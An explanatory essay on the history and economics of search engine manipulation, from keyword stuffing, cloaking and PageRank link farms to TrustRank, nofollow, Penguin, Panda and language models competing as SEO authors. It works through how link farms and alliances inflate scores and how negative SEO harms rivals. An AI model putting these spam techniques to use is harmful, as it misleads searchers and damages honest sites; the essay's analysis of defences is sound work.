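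Ben Basat and colleagues proposed tossing a coin when two pages are nearly equal in quality. The generalist could then expect only 50 from taxes and would do better to write about pensions, leaving taxes to the specialist. With two authors, this rule reduces the worst case from 2 to 1.683. Some randomness can also help when a page may cover two topics, because the broader page then sometimes outranks a narrow one, which gives authors a reason to write it. The drawback is that some searchers see a slightly worse page first.

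The proofs mostly cover cases with two authors and searchers who read only the first result. They also assume that authors profit exactly as much as their readers do, which rules out deception. Any harm from spam would add to these losses.

#### Copying the winner

Real authors don't know the ranking formula. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students compete for 31 queries over eight rounds, usually with five students per query. The students wrote texts of up to 150 words and earned course credit for ranking highly. After each round they saw the ranking and their rivals' texts, but never the formula. Exact copies and texts that repeated the query words too obviously went to the bottom of the ranking.

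Students who kept losing gradually made their texts more like the winners'. They raised or lowered their use of the query words towards the winning text's level. Their texts also moved towards the winners' on properties the students had no reason to think about, such as the proportion of common words like "the" and "of". Most students held first place for no more than three rounds in a row.

Raifer and colleagues showed why copying the winner is reasonable. Suppose an author believes a page scores best with some ideal number of mentions of a phrase, and worse the further it is from that number in either direction. The author's page has two mentions and loses to a page with five. The ideal must then be more than two, but it could be three, five or ten. A small step towards the winner is certainly in the right direction, whereas a jump past five might overshoot, and changing a page takes effort.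 Winners have no reason to change. If every author reasons like this, none can reduce their maximum possible regret by doing something else. The real ranking formula wasn't this simple, but the students behaved as if it were.

The pattern was regular enough to predict. In rounds when first place changed hands, software with no information about the formula predicted whether each previously losing text would win, based on how the text had changed, and was right 87.8% of the time. That is a substantial improvement on the 75.3% accuracy of predicting that every loser would lose again.

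Whether such contests settle down depends partly on what publishers want. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, proved that if a search engine ranks by relevance alone, publishers who keep changing their content to improve their own results eventually reach a point where none wants to change further. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, considered publishers who also want to keep their original content, as most do. Ranking by relevance then often fails to produce a stable outcome, and the instability harms searchers in the long run.

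AI search adds a complication because the answer itself changes when publishers change their pages. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, modelled publishers who want credit in an AI-written answer. If all the credit goes to the page closest to the answer, there may be no stable outcome. In their simulations, sharing credit more smoothly usually led to one, but the stable systems didn't always serve users best.

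#### Language models as the authors

Contests between people are slow and expensive to run, so researchers have begun to use language models as the writers. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) had small models compete for 30 commercial queries over 30 rounds and compared them with students in an earlier contest. The models also copied winners, and their texts were more alike than the students'. By the end, only about half of the five texts in each contest between copies of one model, Gemma, were still distinct. This may be partly because the same model wrote all the texts in a contest, using different invented personalities such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

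When pages become more similar, searchers seem to lose variety more than quality. Three reviewers checked the top-ranked texts, and on average 2.3 to 2.7 of them judged the models' texts to be valid content, not spam or stuffed with keywords, compared with about 2.1 for the students' texts. The models' texts were slightly less relevant, and in the longer contests their quality tended to fall a little over time. Telling the models not to copy made both quality and relevance worse in most rounds, probably because the winning texts were good ones to learn from.

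Language models may also make manipulation more common by making it cheaper. *RLRF* (2025) reports that models given a few examples had already matched human authors in a single round, and that models trained on a ranking system's feedback did better still. A lower cost of manipulation would fall below half the gap for many searches that were not worth manipulating before. However, simulations in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that authors have less influence when a query and the ranking system are of different types, so a search engine that varies its methods may be harder to exploit.

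### Why rewarded signals lose their value

Copying affects the search engine as well as the authors. A ranking signal works because good pages have more of it than poor ones, and copying by poor pages removes that difference.

Suppose that 20 of 100 pages on a subject are good. Sixteen of the good pages have many links, and so do eight of the 80 poor ones, so two thirds of well-linked pages are good. Publishers then learn that links improve rankings, and the publishers of half the poor pages without many links buy them. Now 60 pages are well linked, and the same 16 are good. That is 27%, barely better than the 20% among all pages. Good publishers without many links are now at a greater disadvantage, so they have a reason to buy links too, and once every page has many links, links no longer help to distinguish good pages from poor ones.

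Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed something similar in monetary policy in 1975. It doesn't require dishonesty. Google's Paul Haahr also made this point, and compared the process to evolution. If publishers change their pages at random, keep the changes that bring visitors and imitate successful neighbours, whatever the search engine rewards will spread among them, even if none of them has heard of ranking signals. Raifer's students came close to this, since they matched the winners on properties they didn't know were part of the formula.

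In his posts, which Search Engine Roundtable collected, Haahr also expected signals to decay fastest, with the worst results, where there is a large "distance" between what a signal is supposed to indicate and what people do to get it. Paying for a link, for example, has little to do with earning a good reputation. If a search engine rewarded pages that load quickly, the obvious way to benefit would be to make pages faster. This distance is a useful test for any proposed signal, though most signals of quality resemble links more than loading times.

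The process also explains why publishers feel mistreated. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, compared platforms to someone who rewards a behaviour until businesses become too good at it, then punishes them for it. Search companies have little choice if a signal has stopped working, but publishers who invested in it honestly lose as well.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured the decay in a simulation. One language model ranked pages on six kinds of subject, such as news, books and shopping. Software then identified the five measurable properties, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth of pages from the others. In each round, a second model rewrote an average of about 29% of the losing pages to match the top pages on those properties, without changing their facts. After every five rounds, a third model scored all the pages for accuracy,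 completeness and usefulness.

Over 20 rounds, resemblance to the winners became a worse guide to quality for all six kinds of subject. The correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell by 0.068 on average, and from 0.20 to 0.10 for general web queries. When the second model aimed at randomly chosen properties instead, the correlation barely changed for two of the three subjects tested and fell much less than before for the third. Rewriting in general therefore explains little of the decline.

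These changes are modest, and the relationship was already weak. The pages did not get worse overall, so searchers may still have found good ones even though the search engine lost information. The simulated authors could see what ranks well more clearly than real authors can, which would make the relationship weaken faster. The ranking model also never changed, whereas search companies constantly revise their signals.

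### When SEO helps searchers

The strongest argument in favour of manipulation is that search engines make mistakes, and publishers may know better than the software which pages deserve to rank highly. Berman and Katona (2013), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing*, tested this in a model of two websites and one search engine. Each site offers either high or low quality and earns either a lot or a little from each visitor. The search engine can't see quality directly, so it gives each site a score:

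score = quality + (effectiveness of SEO × effort) + random error

In this model, the results page has one organic link and one advertisement. All SEO is black-hat, because effort raises the score without improving the page. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Searchers are rational, recognise quality once they visit a site, and try the other link if they are disappointed.

Without advertisements, the effect of SEO depends on whether the better site also earns more per visitor. Suppose the better site leads by one point in quality, random error can change the gap between the scores by up to four points either way, and a unit of effort adds one point. With no SEO, the better site ranks first 72% of the time. Now suppose a visitor is worth 3 to one site and 1 to the other. If visitors are worth more to the better site, it spends more on SEO and ranks first 78% of the time. If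 they are worth more to the worse site, the better site ranks first only 63% of the time.

Black-hat SEO can correct a search engine's mistakes, because a site that earns more from each visitor will pay more to be found. Even then, most publishers would prefer that no one used it. In the example, the better site's profit rises by only about 2%, while its rival's falls by a quarter. A better site with more valuable visitors gains only if they are worth more than twice as much as its rival's.

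The case for SEO is stronger when sites can also buy advertisements. A good site that misses first place in the organic results can advertise instead, and searchers disappointed by a poor site will find the good one through its advertisement, so the poor site gains little from ranking first. The good site still wants the top organic link because it saves the cost of advertising, so it outspends its rival on SEO. If both sites can afford to advertise, more effective SEO makes the top organic result more likely to be a good site, even when poor sites earn more per visitor.

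The search engine earns less as a result, because searchers who find a good organic result don't click on advertisements. Berman and Katona argue that this is why search companies fight SEO. That motive is plausible, but Google also publishes a free guide that helps sites rank higher without advertising, which would be hard to explain if revenue were its only concern.

Several of the model's assumptions look doubtful outside it.

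- **Better sites earn more per visitor.** This is reasonable for a manufacturer that charges more for a better product. It fits spam badly. The discount drug sellers and casino pages in Google's own examples of abuse presumably earn a lot from each visitor and offer searchers little.
- **Disappointed searchers keep looking.** In the version with advertisements, a good site reaches every searcher wherever its link appears. In the Powermeter experiment, Google's first choice lost 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place, so many searchers evidently settle for what they see first. That may be harmless if the top two pages are about equally good, but it means that a poor site can gain a lot from first place.
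- **Both sites can afford to advertise.** Many shops can, but a site that earns a cent per visit can't. Berman and Katona accept that sites with free content often have only organic links, and for these sites the benefit of SEO again depends on who earns more.
- **Each site decides once.** In practice, publishers and search engines react to each other for years. The model therefore can't show a signal losing its value as more sites exploit it, or a search engine losing its reputation.

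The model supports the narrower claim that some black-hat SEO can improve results where software measures quality poorly and good sites earn the most. Berman and Katona conclude from it that search engines that already measure quality well should fight SEO hardest, because they make fewer mistakes for it to correct.

In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) reached a related result for AI search when they studied how severely a system should penalise pages that show signs of manipulation. The best penalty becomes weaker as manipulation and good content occur together more often, because penalising manipulation then also penalises good content. Past a certain point, it is best to have no penalty. They suggest also rewarding edits that bring out facts a model can check against the original page, which gives publishers a useful way to compete.

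The case for white-hat SEO is simpler because it can benefit readers directly. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit texts to rank higher while keeping them close to the originals. It competed against students who didn't know they were facing software. The model's texts rose more places in the ranking than the students' and were relevant to the query 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for the students'. Reviewers judged that one version of the system produced good texts more often than the students, 91% against 73%, and the other less often, 82% against 93%. The contest covered only 15 queries and three rounds of editing, and the model was told to stay faithful to the original text, an instruction a spammer would have no reason to give.

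## How did websites exploit keywords and links?

The first web search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. Website owners choose those words, so they could manipulate their rankings at almost no cost. Google's founders then ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them, which are harder for owners to control, but within a few years owners were faking links as well. Google spent about two decades countering both kinds of manipulation, and most of its fixes hurt some honest sites.

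### Repeated and hidden words

If a search engine scores pages by counting words, a page that repeats "maui golf real estate" fifty times ranks above one that uses the phrase twice and then describes the houses. This repetition is called keyword stuffing. It makes a page unpleasant to read, so some owners put the repeated words in the same colour as the background, according to Stanford NLP. Visitors saw blank space, but the search engine recorded the words from the page's code. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that hides thousands of keywords on its home page so that people looking for something else end up there.

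Counting words worked badly even when nobody cheated. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), in which Google's founders described their new search engine, criticised a standard method that ranked pages by how closely their mix of words matched the query. This method often favoured very short pages that contained the query and little else. For the query "Bill Clinton", one major search engine returned a page with a picture and a three-word insult. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name.

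Some search engines also read meta tags, labels in a page's code that describe the page but aren't shown to visitors. Brin and Page wrote that any text hidden from the user "is abused to manipulate search engines", and that numerous companies already specialised in such manipulation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of search engine optimization* records that in 1997 several SEO firms worked out all 35 factors in the ranking formula of Excite, a popular search engine at the time.

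Search companies responded by limiting how much these words could count. In Google's original formula, repeating a word raised a page's score at first, but the gain soon tapered off until further mentions added nothing. Words in titles, links and large type counted for more than ordinary text, as did query words that appeared close together. Brin and Page wanted no single factor to have too much influence. The limit on repetition did little harm to honest pages, but authors who had labelled their pages carefully lost more, because search engines came to ignore accurate labels along with false ones. According to Timelines Wiki, meta tag stuffing stopped working in 2005.

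Once search companies could filter out heavy repetition, spammers turned to cloaking, in which a site's server detects whether a request comes from a search engine's crawler or a person's browser and sends each a different page. A doorway page uses a redirect instead. The crawler indexes text tailored to particular searches, but a person who opens the page is sent to a more commercial one.

Google removed the carmaker BMW from its results in 2006 for cloaking, according to Timelines Wiki. Some site owners broke the rule against cloaking without deceiving anyone, by giving crawlers a plain version of a page they could not otherwise read. Timelines Wiki notes that better ways to make pages accessible arrived around 2006, after which ordinary SEO no longer needed cloaking.

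Google also made mistakes when looking for hidden text. *Google Updates*, a history by the SEO firm Bruce Clay, says that Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who dealt with spam, warned site owners about hidden text before a group of updates in autumn 2005. Afterwards, he invited owners of wrongly removed sites to ask Google to restore them.

### PageRank

Brin and Page's main innovation was PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it, much as scholars judge a paper by its citations. A link from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. The formula is

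PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, and C(T1) is the number of links on page T1. The damping factor, d, is between 0 and 1, and Brin and Page usually set it to 0.85. Each score depends on other scores, so the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Brin and Page could score 26 million pages in a few hours on one workstation.

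Brin and Page explained the formula by imagining a "random surfer" who clicks on links and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps 15% of the time. The more often the surfer visits a page, the higher its score. The average page scores 1 in this version of the formula, although Brin and Page wrote that all the scores add up to one. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15. A link from an average page with ten links adds 0.85 × 1/10 = 0.085, while a link from a page that scores 100 and has ten links adds 8.5.

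That should have made PageRank hard to cheat, because a link from an obscure page is worth very little. Brin and Page made a stronger claim for a variant in which the surfer always jumps to a single chosen page or a small group of pages. They wrote that this "can make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". The standard formula, which lets the surfer jump to any page on the web, turned out to be much easier to manipulate.

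Brin and Page also worried about the search companies themselves, predicting in an appendix that "advertising funded search engines will be inherently biased towards the advertisers". For the search "cellular phone", their prototype returned a study of how phones distract drivers, a result that a company selling phone advertisements would find hard to defend. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that search, which better results would have made unnecessary. The example doesn't show that anyone left the airline out on purpose, but the worry is reasonable, and it resembles Berman and Katona's later argument that good organic results reduce clicks on a search company's advertisements. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive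 search engine run by academics. Google began selling search advertisements through its AdWords programme in October 2000.

### A link farm, worked through

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the ranking of one page, the target, by linking to it. Timelines Wiki dates the first link farms to 1999, when optimisers built them to exploit Inktomi, a search engine that relied on counting links. They also worked on PageRank, because its formula gives every page a score of 0.15 even if no other page links to it. A spammer can create thousands of worthless pages and link them all to the target, which collects these small amounts.

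Suppose that 1,000 pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. No other page links to the farm. Call the target's score x and the score of each of the other pages y. Each farm page has one link, so it passes 85% of its score to the target:

x = 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 × y

The target divides its influence among 1,000 links, so each farm page gets a thousandth of it:

y = 0.15 + 0.85 × x/1,000

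Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 + 0.85 × 1,000)/1.85 = 460, so the target's score is 460 times the average page's. Without link manipulation, a page would need about 5,400 links from average pages with ten outgoing links each to match it.

Each farm page ends up with a score of 0.54, and all 1,001 pages together score 1,001, the same total as 1,001 average pages. The farm adds no score overall and only concentrates it on the page that the spammer wants people to find. The target's links back to the farm pages matter a great deal, because the farm pages pass most of the score they receive straight back to the target. Without those links, the target would score only 128.

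Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of the same pages gives a single target a higher score. They also showed how spammers can gain by cooperating. If two owners, each with a farm of 1,000 pages, link their targets to each other and remove the targets' links back to the farm pages, both targets' scores rise to 851. Each farm page's score falls to the minimum of 0.15, and the targets hold the rest of the total score.

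| Arrangement | Target's score (average page = 1) |
|---|---|
| No links to the target | 0.15 |
| 1,000 farm pages link to the target, which has no links | 128 |
| 1,000 farm pages link to the target, which links back to them | 460 |
| Two farms of 1,000 pages, whose targets link only to each other | 851 each |

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered an alliance of ten link farms, each with between 1,000 and 10,000 pages. If every target page links to all the others, every farm gains, and the smallest gains most. If the target pages form a ring, with each linking only to the next, the largest farm does worse than it would alone, so its owner should leave or negotiate a payment from the others for staying.

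A farm also benefits from links on pages the spammer doesn't own, which the paper calls hijacked links. Suppose a page with a score of 50 has ten links, one of which points to the target. By the paper's formulas, that link raises the target's score by about 15, roughly the same gain as adding 33 pages to the farm. Spammers therefore had good reason to plant links on other people's websites as well as build their own.

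PageRank was only one part of Google's score, so a target page with a PageRank of 460 would not automatically rank first. Still, Bruce Clay's history describes link farms before 2003 as easy to build and effective. From December 2000, Google's browser toolbar showed the PageRank of pages on a scale from 0 to 10, so anyone trading links could estimate a link's value.

The simplest way to detect a farm is to look for regularity. The software that builds most large farms tends to give thousands of pages exactly the same number of links, which rarely happens naturally. Careful spammers can avoid this by making the farm irregular, but that lowers the target's score somewhat. Another method looks for groups of pages that amplify the score they receive from outside, as allied targets do by a factor of nearly seven. Bloggers who often link to one another can produce the same pattern, so a search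 engine that penalised it automatically would also penalise them.

### Google bombing

Google also used the words in a link to judge the page it pointed to. Brin and Page thought that these words often describe a page better than its own text does. The words also help with images and other files that contain no text. Google could list a page that its crawler had never visited, based on the words other pages used to link to it.

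As a result, people could make a page rank for a phrase that appeared nowhere on it if enough of them used that phrase to link to it. This is called Google bombing, and people mostly did it as a joke or a protest. Timelines Wiki dates it to 1999, when a search for "more evil than Satan himself" returned Microsoft's home page first. Bruce Clay mentions a later prank in which a search for "Weapons of Massive Destruction" brought up a fake error page. Obscure phrases worked best because few pages competed for them.

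In January 2007, Google changed its software to detect Google bombing campaigns. The change probably did little harm to honest sites, since hardly anyone depended on visitors from such searches. But the campaigns had shown that strangers could change a company's ranking without its consent, which became a serious problem once Google started penalising sites for bad links.

Google bombing also showed that a link isn't always praise. In late 2010, according to Bruce Clay, news spread of a shop whose terrible customer service attracted links, presumably from people complaining, and the links helped it rank for competitive searches. Google adjusted its ranking within days.

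### The Florida update

In November 2003, Google made a change that removed many top-ranking sites from its results. Site owners called it the Florida update, after a conference that the owner of a webmasters' forum was about to hold in Orlando, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Florida update*. Trade histories date the change to 16 November, but a forum member called synergy (2003) reported major shifts on 14 November in *Update Florida*, with some visible the day before. Synergy thought that spammy competitors had moved down and "good honest pages" had moved up.

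People in the trade disagreed about what Google had changed in its Florida update. Timelines Wiki describes it as an attack on keyword stuffing, whereas Search Engine Journal says that people immediately saw it as a change in how Google calculated links. Both accounts could be true. In *Update Florida*, LaBonne (2003), a site owner whose home page lost its listing, accepted the fault for "lazy keyword stuffing" but added that for a very small business, no listing meant no food.

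Other owners said they had done nothing wrong. Search Engine Journal calls their sites false positives and says the update put many small retailers and affiliates out of business just before the Christmas shopping season. It doesn't say how many, and owners who lost rankings had a reason to claim innocence. But Search Engine Watch's *Florida Google Dance Resources* (2003) describes the outcry as unprecedented, and Craig Nevill-Manning, a Google scientist, apologised at a conference in Chicago for what he called the "roller coaster". StepForth reported him saying that Google knew its changes affected people's livelihoods. Many of the missing sites later returned, but in lower positions.

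Searchers didn't always benefit either. A comment from that December in Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Quotes Google's Rosing on Florida Update* agreed that Google had removed a lot of spam, but said some searches now produced very poor, irrelevant results. This is a likely side effect of penalising pages that seem too well matched to a query, because a good page about "discount camera lenses" will also use those words often.

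### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, who worked at Stanford and Yahoo, developed TrustRank, a method for identifying good sites rather than bad ones. It relies on their observation that people who run good sites seldom link to spam. An expert checks a small number of sites, called seeds, and software uses their links to find others that are probably good.

The good seeds start with equal shares of trust, and every other site starts with none. Each site divides its trust equally among the sites it links to, and the amount passed on shrinks by 15% at every step, so sites far from the seeds get little. For example, suppose two seeds each start with one unit of trust and link to the same site. If one seed has two links and the other has three, the site would get 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a unit, ignoring the shrinkage.

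The calculation is the same as PageRank's, except that when the random surfer jumps, it always lands on a seed. Brin and Page thought this kind of variant almost impossible to mislead, and Gyöngyi and colleagues credit the idea of using it against spam to an earlier paper, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). This method defeats the link farm described above because the 1,000 farm pages have no trust to pass to the target, and adding more pages doesn't change that. The farm helps the target only if a trusted site links to the farm, perhaps because a spammer has left a link on the site's message board. Some spammers also built what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a useful resource, such as a copy of some software documentation, that attracts genuine links and contains hidden links to spam.

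The researchers tested TrustRank on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find good seeds, they ranked sites by how well trust would spread from them and took the top 25,000. Many of these were spam, including copies of a well-known web directory, so they kept only the roughly 7,900 sites listed in a major directory. One researcher examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a government agency, university or company.

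The researchers then divided all the sites into 20 groups in order of PageRank, with each group holding 5% of the total score, and checked 50 sites from each. Nearly 20% of the sites in the second group were spam, even though it contained only the 665 sites ranked just below the top 86. In the ninth and tenth groups, 50% were spam. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank and used groups of the same sizes, they found almost no spam in the top five groups. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by an average of seven groups.

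TrustRank worked much less well for small sites. About 13 million of the 31 million sites had no links from other sites, so they received no trust, whether good or bad. Among the sites the researchers had checked, keeping only the first ten groups would have given a selection that was 86% good, against 82% for the whole sample, and would have left out 45% of the good sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this hardly mattered, because sites without links rank low anyway. It would matter to the owner of a good new site, which might need a link from a site close to a government agency or a university in the network of links before it received any trust.

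The same researcher judged both the seeds and the test sites because the team couldn't find an expert at a search company with the time. He could not properly evaluate 43 sites, mostly East Asian ones without an English version. A later method compared each site's PageRank with the score it got when only known good sites received the initial share. A large gap suggested that the site's rank came from a link farm. The method flagged about 25,000 sites in the AltaVista index, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that roughly 95% were the targets of large farms. Even at that accuracy, a search engine that penalised every flagged site would have wrongly penalised more than 1,000.

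### Comment spam and nofollow

Blogs gave spammers an easy source of links. Most blogs let readers comment, and a comment could contain a link to a site such as a discount pharmacy. Each link came from a real site with a real reputation, and spammers could use software to post thousands of them.

In Google's *Preventing comment spam* (18 January 2005), Cutts and a colleague announced nofollow, a tag that a site could add to a link's code. Google would give the linked page no ranking credit for a tagged link. Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN supported the tag, and the makers of popular blogging software, including WordPress and LiveJournal, agreed to add it automatically to links that visitors posted. Google stressed that the tag was not a negative vote against the linked page, so a spammer could not use it to harm someone else.

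The tag also removed the little credit that a page had earned when an honest commenter, such as a specialist, left a helpful link to it on a blog. In 2007, Willison, a software developer, noted a suggestion that blogs remove the tag after a few days, once their owners had had time to delete the spam. The Signpost's *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005) reported that Wikipedia's editors developed the feature quickly, then debated whether to apply it selectively.

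The nofollow tag didn't stop comment spam. Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow”*, reported a prediction that spammers would carry on regardless in case they reached an undefended site. He was more optimistic, but the prediction was right. Automated comments cost almost nothing, so they are worth posting even if they rarely work. Readers may also click on the links. In 2019, Google closed the comments on its own blog for site owners because most were irrelevant or spam. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam* adds that few blogs still allowed comments by then.

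Optimisers also used the tag to direct more of a page's influence to the links they chose, a practice called PageRank sculpting. In PageRank's formula, a page splits its influence among its links. If a shop's home page had ten links and the owner tagged the five that led to minor pages such as the privacy policy, the other five might each receive a fifth of the influence instead of a tenth. Timelines Wiki records that in 2009 Google announced an attempt to stop the practice.

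Nofollow also deprived Google of information. Even an untrustworthy link contains words that describe another page, and patterns of unnatural links help Google find spam. Google (2019) therefore announced on 10 September that it would treat the tag as a hint rather than an order. It also added two tags, one for paid links and one for links posted by users. Google expected to keep ignoring most nofollow links in ranking, but site owners could no longer be certain that it would.

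### The Penguin update

By 2012, link spam had become more elaborate. Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (24 April 2012) announced a change, later known in the trade as Penguin, that would lower the rankings of sites Google believed were breaking its rules through keyword stuffing or link schemes. In one of Google's examples, software had rewritten a page's text until it made no sense, and the page's links were unrelated to its subject. Google expected users to notice a difference in about 3.1% of English searches and 5% of Polish ones, because the amount of spam varied by language.

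Penguin penalised whole sites and ran only occasionally, so a site that removed its bad links did not recover until Google next ran the software. Penguin's third major release came on 17 October 2014 and the fourth nearly two years later, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*. The wait could harm a business more than the original penalty. The page in the earlier example earned $6,000 a month in first place. If it lost all its search visitors in October 2014 and its owner repaired the links the next day, it would still have lost about $138,000 by the next release.

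Google changed this on 23 September 2016. In Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016), Gary Illyes, of its ranking team, explained that Penguin now ran continuously, so a site could recover soon after Google crawled it again. Penguin also now "devalues spam" instead of lowering the ranking of a whole site, though Google told Search Engine Land that this could still affect more than single pages. Broadly, Google had moved from punishing sites for bad links towards ignoring the links.

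### Harming rivals with bad links

The change also weakened negative SEO, the practice of trying to lower a competitor's ranking. A page's owner can't stop other people from linking to it, so if Google punishes sites for bad links, anyone can try to get a rival punished by buying bad links to its site. Google's software can't tell who paid for the links. Google already counted incoming links against sites before Penguin. Bruce Clay quotes Cutts's explanation that an update in late 2005 affected sites with "very low trust in the inlinks or the outlinks".

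In the same example, first place was worth $2,520 a month more than second. If the publisher in second place had bought bad links to the leader, and the leader had happened to be caught by the October 2014 release, the publisher would have gained up to $58,000 before the next release. Slow recovery made the attack more profitable. Unlike someone who buys links to their own site, the attacker would have put no site of their own at risk. So the threat of a penalty, which should deter owners of valuable sites from cheating, does not deter them from this kind of attack.

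How often negative SEO happened is hard to establish, because attackers have no reason to confess and owners who bought bad links themselves have an incentive to blame a rival. It would have failed whenever Google correctly judged that the links were not the site's own work. Under the 2016 approach, Google aims to ignore bad links, so an attacker should gain nothing by buying them for a competitor.

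Ignoring bad links has a drawback too, because it reduces the risk for people who buy links to their own sites. The $3,000 scheme in the earlier example made a profit of $7,080 before any penalty, and only the threat of removal made it not worth the risk for owners of valuable sites. If Google merely stops counting the links, the owners keep that profit. Ignoring links therefore deters buyers only if Google identifies the links quickly, ideally before they have any effect. If they never have an effect, the buyer has wasted $3,000 and will probably not try again.

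Google did not give up penalties entirely. In 2019, it still warned that untagged paid links could lead to one.

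## What changed when search engines began judging the quality of content and sites?

By the late 2000s, a publisher could fill Google's results with poor pages without stuffing keywords or buying links. Companies known as content farms published huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people searched for. The articles were readable, matched the query and broke no clear rule. To demote them, Google had to judge the quality of the writing itself, which neither word counts nor links measured well.

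### Content farms

Demand Media, an American company founded in 2006, ran the best-known content farm. Its software looked for phrases that many people searched for, that advertisers paid well to appear beside and that few pages answered. Editors turned the phrases into titles, and freelancers wrote the articles, typically for about $15 each. Many appeared on eHow, a site of instructions for everyday tasks. Wired reported in 2009 that the company was producing about 4,000 articles and videos a day. When it went public in January 2011, investors valued it at roughly $1.5 billion.

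The company set an article's budget by the income it expected the article to earn. At one cent per visit, as in the earlier example, a $15 article pays for itself after 1,500 visits, or about four a day for a year. Adding a $50 expert review would raise that to 6,500 visits. The review would bring few extra visitors unless Google could recognise its value, so it made sense for the company to publish text just good enough to rank.

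### How Panda scored quality

Google launched a change against such sites in the United States on 24 February 2011 and said it would noticeably affect 11.8% of searches. People in the trade came to call it Panda, after Navneet Panda, one of the engineers behind it.

Two senior Google engineers, Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, explained the method to Wired the following month. Google pays people to rate pages and search results. It showed these raters a sample of sites and asked, for example, whether they would give a site their credit card details or give their children medicine it recommended. The engineers then looked for measurable properties that separated the sites the raters trusted from the others.

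The standard way to do this is regression. Each rated site has a list of measurements, x₁ to xₙ, and the software looks for the weights that best reproduce the raters' answers:

quality = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Once the software has found the weights, it can score millions of sites that no rater has seen. Google has not published Panda's formula, but notes of a call with its staff, released by the US Department of Justice in its antitrust case against the company, describe a similar procedure for most of Google's signals. Engineers run a regression on data on pages, users' clicks and raters' labels. They can inspect and adjust almost every signal, apart from two built on language models.

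An invented formula shows how useful sites can suffer. Suppose the regression finds quality = σ(2 − 3a − 4c), where a is the share of the page filled by advertisements and c is the share of the text that also appears on other sites.

| Site | Advertisements | Copied text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's guide | 10% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Content farm | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Small shop that uses manufacturers' product descriptions | 0% | 80% | 0.23 |

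The shop scores below the farm, although the shop's customers may be happy with it. The formula is right on average, because raters did tend to distrust sites with a lot of copied text. But it measures properties that usually accompany poor quality, and some good sites have them too.

Even a small error rate matters when most sites are useful. If 5,000 of 100,000 sites are content farms, and the software catches 90% of the farms but also flags 3% of the other sites, it will flag 4,500 farms and 2,850 useful sites. Almost two in five of its flags would be wrong.

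Google checked Panda against data from a browser extension it had recently released, which let people block sites from their search results. It said that Panda had demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, even though Panda did not use the blocking data. This is good evidence about how Panda treated the worst sites, but weak evidence about how it treated borderline ones.

Panda also judged a site as a whole, so it could make a second kind of mistake, demoting good pages because they shared a site with weak ones. For example, a forum with 200 excellent answers that scored 0.9 each and 800 neglected questions that scored 0.2 each would average 0.34. If Google demoted sites below 0.4, the excellent answers would be demoted too. Deleting 400 of the neglected questions would raise the average to 0.43, above the threshold. The real calculation was surely more complicated, but Google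 did advise owners to remove, merge or move weak pages. HubPages, which hosted articles by thousands of amateur writers, gave each writer a separate subdomain in 2011 and reported that some of them recovered.

eHow came through the first version of Panda fairly well, but it lost visibility after Google extended the change that April. By the end of the year, Demand Media's shares had fallen to less than half their offer price.

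### Clicks as a signal

Human raters can judge only a tiny sample of the web, but every search provides evidence of what people think of the results. Someone who clicks a result, comes straight back and tries another was probably disappointed. According to the plaintiffs' account in *Google’s Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*, Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft said at the US antitrust trial that if people have already made a query, their clicks and quick returns show which results are good, and the search engine can simply memorise them.

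Google had been evasive about whether it used clicks to rank pages. The trial largely settled the question in 2023. *Former Googler* (2023) reports that Eric Lehman, who had worked at Google for 17 years, testified that "pretty much everyone knows we're using clicks in rankings". According to notes from the US Department of Justice, the system is called Navboost. It measures how often users clicked each page for each query over the most recent 13 months, separately by location and type of device. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* quotes a description of it as "just a giant table". According to the notes, Google also has a measure of page quality called Q*, and PageRank still feeds into Google's quality signals.

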